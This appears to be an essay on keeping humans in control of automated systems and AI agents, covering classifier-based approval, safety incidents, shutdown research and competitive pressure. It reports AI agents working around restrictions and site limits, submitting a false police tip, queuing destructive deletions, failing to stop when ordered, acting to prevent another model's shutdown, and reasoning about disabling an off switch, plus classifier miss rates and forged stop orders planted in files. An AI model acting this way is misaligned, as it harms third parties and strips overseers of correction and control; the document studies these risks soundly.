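Fatigue explains part of the result. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But even early on, they missed about five out of six, so shorter sessions alone would not make prompts a reliable safeguard.

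Programmers might be more careful with their own work than paid testers who risked nothing in a practice environment, but they would have to be more than six times as vigilant to match the automatic check. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because customers who answer fewer prompts can use its agent more. It reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

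### Checks that replace the prompt

Auto mode sends each action through a classifier, a model that looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude can look for a safer way to do the task or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking for approval.

In one of Anthropic's own sessions, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran, while a person who was only watching would probably have reacted too late.

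On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced that most of its Claude apps would follow. People using these defaults no longer approve ordinary actions in advance, but they can still interrupt.

Brokers' limits on trading programs work in a similar way, but they only compare a number with a threshold, while auto mode has to judge what an action would do. The same command can be routine in one place and destructive in another. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced an early version, warned that the classifier could allow risky actions if it had too little information about the user's systems, and that it could also block harmless ones.

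Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary use should be lower. Anthropic has added a category for leaks of code or passwords, which the classifier is designed never to approve. This resembles the hard blocks at Citigroup, except that a user can leave auto mode and run the action anyway.

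Evidence from real use also favours auto mode, but less clearly. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

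### Reviewing the finished work

When nobody approves an agent's individual steps, more depends on the review at the end. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs research agents overnight, and its engineers review the finished code changes in the morning. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code by April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and engineers approved it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

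Human review of agents' code has become a bottleneck. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) summarises a study of more than 700 software firms, in which programmers with AI agents produced far more code but their companies released no more software. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, on the French site Developpez.com, adds that requests for review nearly doubled and review times rose by 49%. The firms still relied on a person's judgement before release, and this caused delays.

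People steer agents and contribute to the work as well as approving it. In October 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (covered in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). A person who steers an agent stays familiar with the work, unlike one who only watches.

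The 88% measures how often code changes needed steering or a contribution from a person, not how often a person caught something harmful. The other 12% or so needed neither. In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). That is consistent with the 88% figure if AI does much of the work while people choose its direction.

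### A false tip and 81 days

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model indicated on a form that it might have information about a murder listed there. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

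The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, the date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the submission. The police called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Some of the 81 days may have passed after Anthropic found the tip, but either way the delay was of a different order from those in the earlier cases:

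| Case | Time until people stopped or reported the error |
|---|---|
| Salem reactor, 25 February 1983 | About 25 seconds |
| Citigroup's mistaken order, 2022 | About 14 minutes |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes |
| CrowdStrike's faulty update, 2024 | 78 minutes |
| False tip in Philadelphia, 2026 | 81 days |

The false tip did far less harm than most of these errors, so it naturally attracted less attention. It was also much harder to notice, because a false tip looks like any other tip. By contrast, Knight's staff could see its positions growing on their screens, and CrowdStrike's customers had computers that wouldn't start. The closest precedent is Wiener's bottle factory, whose owner also learned of the problem months too late.

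If the software had asked a person before submitting anything to a real website, this form would have been easy to refuse, because an AI model clearly has no evidence about a murder in Philadelphia. But a reviewer with hundreds of forms to check might have approved it without reading it closely.

The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes models that ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached restricted data, and got around limits on a tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies, all of which Anthropic notified. The company found minimal real-world impact and considered the cases much less severe than the break-ins during security tests that it had disclosed earlier that year.

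Anthropic described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company said it was changing Claude's training to make this less likely. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

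Suspending access resembles the Air Force's decision in 2003 to withdraw the Patriot crews' authority to fire. It removes the danger during these tests whether or not anyone understands the cause. But it may also make the tests less realistic, so that a model's mistakes on real websites don't show up before customers use it. The suspension also doesn't affect other uses of the models.

### Searching the records

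Finding break-ins afterwards can take a lot of work. In an earlier search for them, Anthropic first went through about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did during a task, and found three incidents, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In August the company examined some transcripts it had overlooked and found a fourth incident, from January.

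It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Reading the 9.2 million transcripts at five minutes each would have taken about 767,000 hours, a year's work for more than 380 people.

Only another machine can review records on this scale, so people have to rely on it to select the cases they should examine. They can partly check its selection by reading a random sample, which measures common errors well but is likely to miss an event that happens four times in 481 million transcripts. It is somewhat reassuring that the search found the four known incidents again, but this can't rule out incidents of a kind that neither search would detect.

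Anthropic has since added a classifier to its test environments that detects when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The classifier automatically blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Much like a reactor's automatic shutdown, it stops the task before people investigate.

Auto mode is more permissive, since Claude may look for another way to do the task after a block. This saves the user many interruptions, and the classifier also checks the new approach. But the October cases show that a model looking for another approach sometimes takes one it shouldn't. Ending the task is safer when leaving it unfinished does little harm, as in most tests.

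### Rules for stopping

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown, the most basic of the conditions that Soares and colleagues set for correctable AI. It also requires them to fail a task rather than work around the rules, which addresses the behaviour that Anthropic calls persistence.

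Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027, so nobody knows yet how well models will follow it. The rule about failing a task may be the harder one to teach. Agents are useful largely because they can get past obstacles such as a broken link or a missing file, so training must teach them to distinguish these from limits that someone set on purpose.

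Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

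The duty applies only to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing whether someone can get credit. It would not normally cover an agent that repairs an online shop, but it would cover the same model if an employer used it to rank candidates. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duty to no later than December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

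Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers both a person's ability to stop the system and the quality of that person's judgement, and it scales the requirements to the system's risk and autonomy. It sets no minimum time per decision and no maximum number of decisions per person. An employer whose agent ranks 2,000 applicants a day could give one trained recruiter the power to override every ranking. That recruiter would have about 14 seconds per applicant in an eight-hour day.

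## Which limits carry over from narrow systems to general-purpose AI

Where people are too slow or too few to judge each action, they depend on limits that someone set in advance, such as price bands, reactor trips and braking curves. These limits work because the systems they govern meet most of six conditions:

- The machine has a short list of possible actions.
- A measurable quantity signals danger.
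- Stopping leads to a safe state.
- One authority can halt every participant.
- People can cap or undo the loss when the machine acts by mistake.
- The machine does not act on the fact that people may stop it.

| | Few actions | Measurable danger | Safe to stop | One authority | Errors capped or undone | Does not anticipate a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot air defence | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes |
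| US share trading | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Isolating hacked computers | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Security updates | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Reactor shutdown | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power grids | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Railway braking | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A danger signal counts as partial if it can mislead. Patriot's radar tracked the British Tornado, but the aircraft's flight path also matched that of a missile. Security alerts are often false, and crash reports reveal a bad update only after it has done damage. In Spain, low frequency triggered load shedding, but the underlying problem was high voltage.

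Stopping is not a safe fallback for the Patriot air defence system, because holding fire may let a missile through, or for power grids, because a blackout is itself the disaster. Stopping generally works for the other systems, but there are exceptions. A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, a burning train should leave the tunnel before it stops, and a trading firm that stops partway may be left with half a hedge. Isolating a laptop is safer than isolating the server that runs an online shop. Withdrawing a faulty update protects only the computers that have not yet loaded it.

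Commanders can halt their own Patriot batteries but not the enemy's missiles, and a company can isolate only its own computers. Grid operators can disconnect lines and customers, but power plant owners have often chosen their own protection settings.

The column on errors covers the harm a machine does by acting when it should not. A needless reactor trip interrupts electricity generation and a needless stop delays a train, but nobody can undo a Patriot hit. A needless disconnection on a grid may be harmless or start a cascade. Technicians repaired the computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed, though it took days. Exchanges cancel only some bad trades. After Knight Capital's error in 2012, the New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 shares but cancelled trades in six, according to City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*.

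Share trading is the only case where the prospect of a halt may change behaviour, as when investors in Shanghai had reason to sell before the circuit breaker closed the market. No machine in the other rows reacts to the possibility of being switched off. The systems in all seven rows can also take only a short list of actions. General-purpose agents may not meet either condition.

### Complexity, coupling and damage

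The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of accidents after studying Three Mile Island, and it helps to explain why the six conditions matter. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* describes two properties of risky systems. Interactive complexity means small failures in different parts can combine in ways that no designer expected and no operator can follow. Tight coupling means the process has no slack, so people cannot delay a step, change the order or find a substitute.

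A system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have an accident in which minor failures combine and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow calls such an accident "normal" because it follows from the structure of the system, even if it is rare. Perrow's chart of industries places nuclear plants in this group. Railways and power grids are tightly coupled too, but their parts interact in simpler ways.

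When a system can take only a few actions, failures can combine in fewer ways. A halt, a cap on losses or a way to undo mistakes loosens the coupling between parts of the system, so a failure spreads less easily. A measurable danger signal lets a machine respond before anyone has understood the failure, as the exchange's computer did when it paused trading in E-mini futures.

A single authority is harder to provide without drawbacks. Tightly coupled systems need central control, because someone must act at once with a view of the whole system. But complex systems need local control, because only the people close to the work can make sense of an unexpected combination of failures. Perrow found no clear way to have both without redesigning the system and accepting lower efficiency.

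Researchers disagree about which accidents normal accident theory explains. Paul Scharre's study for CNAS counts Fukushima as a normal accident. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, disagrees because the plant's owner had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. *Machine Failing* raises a similar objection about Patriot's failure at Dhahran in 1991, because specialists already had a fix. Many accidents may therefore be more preventable than the theory suggests. Limits are useful whether or not an accident was preventable, because a cap on losses works even if nobody has predicted the fault.

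Scharre's own contribution is a way to think about the size of the loss. The damage potential of an automated weapon is the harm it could do before a person can correct it. This depends on the harm from each action, the weapon's speed, its ammunition and reach, and the delay before correction. Identical weapons share the same software flaws, so a military also has to count the copies. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once, but thousands of copies of a program might. Leaving reach aside, a simple formula for this is

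*D* = *N* × *h* × min(*k*, *r* × *t*)

where *N* is the number of copies, *h* is the harm per action, *r* is the number of actions per minute, and *t* is the number of minutes until someone steps in. The limit *k* is the most actions each copy can take before it runs out of ammunition, money or permission. If people are slow, *t* is large, and only a small *k* keeps the damage down. Knight's faulty router had no working *k*, so its losses grew until staff stopped it.

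### Where general-purpose agents fall short

An agent with a browser and a command line can take far more actions than a short list could cover, and this is much of what makes it useful. No single measurement shows that it has gone wrong, either. Anthropic's automatic check therefore has to evaluate each command, and it misses some dangerous ones.

General-purpose AI agents are easier to stop safely than narrow systems, since a half-written program can be left unfinished without harm. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. Programmers can usually undo an agent's changes to their code by restoring an earlier version, but they can't make a leaked password secret again.

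A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off every user at once, but no one can do this once people can download the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. People can keep running their copies whatever the developer decides, much as other cryptocurrency exchanges can keep trading when one pauses.

Unrestricted agents therefore fail, or only partly meet, the first five conditions. The sixth, that the machine does not act in anticipation of being stopped, needs closer examination because engineers of reactors and trains never had to consider it.

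### Why an agent might avoid shutdown

Soares and colleagues argue that an agent pursuing almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it will usually achieve more of the goal that way. Even without a survival instinct, a sufficiently capable agent could therefore consider disabling its off switch, persuading people not to press it, or building another agent without one.

It is hard to set the right reward for shutting down. Suppose an agent scores 10 points for finishing its task, and there is an even chance that someone will press its shutdown button first. The agent can disable the button, but loses 1 point for doing so. If shutting down scores 4, the agent averages 7 points by leaving the button alone and gets 9 by disabling it. If shutting down scores 16, the agent does best by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. If shutting down scores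 10, the agent gains nothing by disabling the button or getting it pressed, but it also has no reason to repair the button if it breaks. Soares and colleagues did not find a scoring rule that met all their requirements.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for a positive reason for a robot to leave its off switch working. In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain about *U*, the action's value to the person, which is negative if the action is harmful. Switching off has a value of 0.

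A person who always chooses correctly allows the action only when *U* is positive. The central result is then

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

where E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The left side is the value of waiting. The right side is the value of the better alternative, acting at once or switching off. Waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or harmful.

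Suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, because the person blocks the action when it would be harmful.

The argument weakens if the person makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone and should not give the child an off switch. Inattentive adults can create a similar problem. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, and the payoffs are the same as before. Acting at once is worth 8.5, and waiting for a perfect reviewer is worth 9.5. If the reviewer approves 97% of good actions and blocks only 14% of bad ones, waiting is worth about 8.4. Those rates are close to what Anthropic measured among users and testers of its coding agent.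 A robot built to serve the person would do slightly better by bypassing the reviewer.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, giving a robot a strong reason to wait reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. A long list of possible actions may therefore make an agent harder to correct as well as harder to check.

Soares and colleagues had already objected that uncertainty about the goal is not enough. An agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, yet still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) makes the same objection with an AI that is sure it should fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and unsure only which colour that is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge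 that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide alone.

### Do current models stop when told?

Developers do not give today's language models an explicit scoring rule for shutdown, so neither argument settles how these models behave. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by inserting stop requests into records of agents at work. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator.

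Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on a set of software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. The rates varied widely between models. On the command-line tasks, Qwen 3.8 27B, which has downloadable weights, failed to comply 11.7% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol failed 0.3% of the time, and Anthropic's Fable 5 never did.

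In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model confirmed that the request was genuine. Models often gave unfinished work as their reason. One responded to a stop order about its nearly exhausted budget by trying to apply its fix faster. This looks more like what Anthropic calls persistence than an attempt to survive, although a model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its behaviour.

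Without the signature check, failures on the command-line tasks rose to 23% for Fable 5 and 47.5% for Qwen. Ignoring an unsigned request can be sensible, because it may be forged. When Biyani and colleagues hid false stop orders in files the models read, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen none. If a model cannot verify a stop order, training it to obey more readily may also help an attacker halt it.

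Other experiments have found behaviour that looks more deliberate. Fortune (2026) reported on a working paper in which all seven models tested acted to prevent the shutdown of another model. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025, so it does not cover the newest models. It rated the evidence for self-preservation, and for loss of control overall, as "weakly plausible", largely because the experiments were artificial. The rating describes how strong the evidence is, not how likely either outcome is.

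Operators therefore can't assume that an agent will always stop when asked. But most of the failures that Biyani and colleagues found would matter less if stopping the agent did not depend on the model. The software that carries out the agent's commands can block any further ones, whatever the model outputs.

### A general model in a narrow envelope

A company can still limit a general-purpose model's powers by restricting the tools, data and money that the surrounding software lets it use. Uuk and colleagues cite earlier researchers who focused on models' permissions and the settings in which they are used, because so little is known about their own tendencies.

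Scharre compares two anti-radar weapons to show how much limits on flight time and search area matter. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator has chosen. The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself on impact, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Even if both used the same sensor and targeting program, a fault that caused them to misidentify friendly radars as enemy ones would be more dangerous in the Harpy, because it has more time and space in which to find a friendly radar.

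For example, a company might use an agent to pay its invoices. The agent compares each invoice with the order and the delivery record, and can only pay it, hold it or pass it to a person. The payment system, which the agent cannot alter, allows payments only to registered suppliers, up to $10,000 each and $50,000 a day. Staff have 24 hours to cancel a payment before the money leaves the company.

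The daily limit corresponds to *k* in the damage formula. If staff discover at the end of the fifth day that every payment was wrong, they can still cancel that day's payments, so the company loses at most $200,000. But if 1,000 companies use the same agent and the same kind of forged invoice gets past every copy, the total loss could reach $200 million. A bank or software supplier that serves them all would also need a limit on the total.

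The envelope limits the harm from the agent's mistakes but doesn't prevent them. A false invoice for $9,000 from a registered supplier would break no rule, and a dishonest supplier could split a large claim into small ones. Comparing the running total with the original order would catch the splitting. A forged stop order hidden in an invoice would do little harm, because a late payment is usually a minor problem. In this job, the general model meets the conditions about as well as a trading program does.

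Now suppose the company tells the agent to run the whole finance department. It must choose suppliers, negotiate contracts, prepare the payroll, answer staff and set up other agents to help.

| Condition | Paying invoices | Running the department |
|---|---|---|
| Few actions | Pay, hold or ask | Almost anything a manager can do online |
| Measurable danger | Amounts, duplicates, daily total | Spending, but not a bad contract or a leaked salary |
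| Safe to stop | Suppliers wait | Staff may go unpaid and tax deadlines may pass |
| One authority | Staff revoke its access | Agents run by other companies may continue |
| Errors capped or undone | Daily limit and 24-hour delay | Signed contracts and sent emails stand |
| Does not anticipate a stop | Cannot alter the limits even if it does | May control its own permissions |

A spending cap is a much weaker limit on an agent that does a finance manager's job. An email costs nothing to send, but it could commit the company to a $5 million contract. The job also includes setting payment limits and access rights, so the agent may control the limits that are supposed to contain it. This makes a tendency to work around obstacles far more dangerous than it is in an agent that can only pay, hold or ask.

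The change also tightens the coupling. Perrow's chart places universities and government agencies with several goals among systems that are complex but loosely coupled. In an office, a mistaken decision may sit in an inbox until a colleague notices it. An agent that approves a supplier, signs the contract and pays the first bill within a minute removes that delay, so failures can spread before anyone sees them, even though the department's work is no more complex than before.

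Perrow recommends building systems from modules so that a failure in one does not spread to the rest. A company could have one agent propose suppliers, a second check them and a third pay them, while people sign the contracts. But agents built on the same model may make the same mistakes. If a forged document deceives both of the first two agents, the second agent's check adds nothing, just as a reactor's backup channels do not protect against a software error they all share.

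The company could reduce this risk by using a different model or a fixed rule for the check. It would still need people where one agent hands work to another, and would give up some of the speed and savings that a competitor with fewer checks could keep.

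## Whether competition will remove human control over general-purpose AI

A company that keeps people at every point where one agent hands work to another may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Some researchers expect this kind of pressure to end human control over AI altogether. Their argument has five steps:

1. Checking what an AI system does takes time or money.
2. An organisation that checks less acts sooner or charges less, so it wins customers, trades or battles.
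3. Its rivals check less too, or they shrink and disappear.
4. Eventually AI systems make most decisions, and no organisation can take them back alone without losing to the others.
5. People have then lost control, although nobody chose to give it up.

### Three versions of the argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, argues that selection can remove human control without anyone intending it. Natural selection works wherever things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread. Suppose firms that check their AI systems lightly make up a tenth of an industry and grow 20% a year, while careful firms grow 10%. Even if no firm changes its policy, the firms that check lightly will make up half the industry after about 25 years. If those firms grow 50% a year instead, it will take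 about seven years.

Hendrycks applies the same reasoning to AI systems themselves. Developers copy and build on the systems that perform best. If deceiving people or gaining power helps a system perform well, those traits will spread too.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence even if no AI system ever sought power. Governments serve citizens partly because they need taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and companies serve people partly because they need staff and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people. The losses can also reinforce each other, for example if companies that earn money through AI spend some of it lobbying for rules that favour more AI. This helps explain why people might be unable to regain control through their votes or spending.

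Paul Scharre, who wrote *Army of None*, is concerned that if two countries' automated forces reacted to each other as trading programs did in the Flash Crash, a minor clash could grow into a "flash war" before either government understood it. If each side's machines answered a shot within one second, they could fire ten shots each in 20 seconds, less than half the time the ship's officer needed for a single decision. In 2010 an exchange had authority over all the traders and could pause the market, but Scharre points out that no one has such authority over both sides in a war.

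### What the precedents say about each step

How much checking slows work depends on whether a person or a program does it. Anthropic's business customers completed about 25% more code changes when an automatic check replaced permission prompts, and in the company's test that check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Competition gave these customers a reason to remove the person but not the check. In a trading race that lasts microseconds, however, the delay from even an automatic check can lose the trade.

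Competition favours careless firms most strongly when other people bear the losses from their mistakes. In the growth example, firms that check lightly lose their whole advantage if accidents put more than about 8% of them out of business each year. Knight Capital paid for its own error, but CrowdStrike's customers bore most of the losses from its faulty update.

Rivals gave up prior human approval one after another where reaction time decided who won, as in electronic trading. Defenders against ballistic missiles and fast computer worms gave it up for a similar reason. Prior approval has lasted longer elsewhere. The US Navy kept a setting in which Aegis crews fire every missile themselves, and after Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, the US Army went back to requiring an operator's consent before the system fired.

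Competition can also weaken human approval without removing it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the US military used Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, to propose and rank targets within minutes. By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. At ten minutes of one officer's time per target, seven or eight officers working eight-hour shifts could have reviewed each day's targets, so the number of targets alone didn't rule out careful review. But commanders valued Maven because it let them act before the enemy could react, and critics feared that approval would become a formality.

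Reviewers with more time would still have missed some errors. A US strike on a school in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them children, and officials blamed outdated maps rather than new technology. A reviewer who relied on the same maps would probably have missed the mistake.

The precedents fit the fourth step least well, because people who lost the power to approve actions in advance often kept or strengthened their ability to stop the system. Market-wide trading halts followed the 1987 crash, stronger reactor protection followed the failed shutdown at Salem, and automatic braking on American railways followed the Chatsworth collision. Each time, an authority imposed the same rule on all the organisations concerned, so none could gain an advantage by ignoring it.

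This pattern fails where nobody has authority over all the competitors. No regulator could pause the whole cryptocurrency market in October 2025, and none would be able to pause a flash war. The pattern can also be slow. After the Chatsworth train collision, the wait for automatic braking lasted 12 years.

Reform also depends on an accident that people notice and survive. An error like the false tip in Philadelphia can go unreported for months. The decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe might never produce a single accident for legislators to respond to. The first flash war, by contrast, might do too much damage for a later rule to help much.

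### The decision to launch nuclear weapons

Competition does not seem to always remove people from fast decisions. Despite decades of rivalry, no nuclear state is known to have handed the decision to launch nuclear weapons to a machine. A leader might have ten minutes or less to make that decision before an enemy's warheads arrive, because a long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and detecting and confirming an attack uses up part of that time.

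On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm, because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, doubted the new system, and had no confirmation from ground radar. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

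Petrov compared the machine's output with other information, as the officers of the southern Patriot battery did in 2003. But his job was to report an attack, not to order a launch, so nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if he had reported one.

Two years later the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a system for retaliating even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) recounts that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. In the version they built, leaders would activate the system in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could send up rockets to broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles. It is unclear how free those officers were to refuse.

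Perimeter also gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait. If they could count on retaliation even after their own deaths, they didn't have to launch on an uncertain warning. Nuclear-armed submarines have a similar effect because they are likely to survive a first strike. A state with such forces gains little by deciding a few minutes sooner than its rival, and it could be destroyed if it launches by mistake. The second step of the competition argument therefore fails here.

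Requiring human approval for a nuclear launch is also almost no burden in normal times, because no one is launching anything. A programmer who faces 200 permission prompts a day is constantly interrupted. The nuclear case is therefore good evidence that rivals can keep a person in the loop for a rare and catastrophic decision, but weak evidence that they will do so for thousands of routine ones.

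In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's command software.

The Senate's draft defence bill would write a similar rule into American law by banning AI from making launch decisions. Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023, according to the Arms Control Association. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also prohibit the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, but the draft would not. Under the draft, a person would make the final decision, but AI could still shape the options. A president who saw only a machine-generated warning and list of targets would have little basis for doubting either, much like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

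### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, put direct pressure on Anthropic, the maker of the general-purpose model Claude. American defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the military had combined it with Maven to produce lists of targets. The contracts barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

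*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts a meeting on 24 February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised them. He gave the company until 27 February to agree or be designated a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts. Hegseth also warned that the department might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

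Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but argued that current AI models are not reliable enough to control them and that the necessary safeguards don't yet exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability, but the department had not accepted.

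The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hours later OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". So the Pentagon replaced Anthropic with a competitor, but that competitor may have had some limits too.

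The Pentagon's case was about who should control military operations. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department said it did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, but would not let a supplier rule out lawful uses. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, testified that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the department to call them in real time for any exception. Such a call would have taken some of the time available to act, as the Patriot batteries' requests to the Air Force did in 2003. Michael also feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation.

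Anthropic replied that it can't do this. Once it has delivered a model to the military, it can't see how the military uses the model, change the model or shut it down, and the limits on use exist only in the contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had produced no evidence to the contrary. On 27 August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and set aside the designation.

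On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's second designation, made under a different law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority held motive to be irrelevant under this law, though it did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions. Even without a remote off switch, Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the military can't use old versions for ever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that any replacement for Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

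Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, said at a hearing in May that the Pentagon would still be dealing with an unpredictable model even without a kill switch. Anthropic gave unreliability as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, and the government gave unpredictability as a reason to keep Claude out of its systems. Every current model is unpredictable to some degree, so replacing Claude with a competitor's model doesn't remove the problem.

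On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely. The second designation remains in force. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department had planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by that month.

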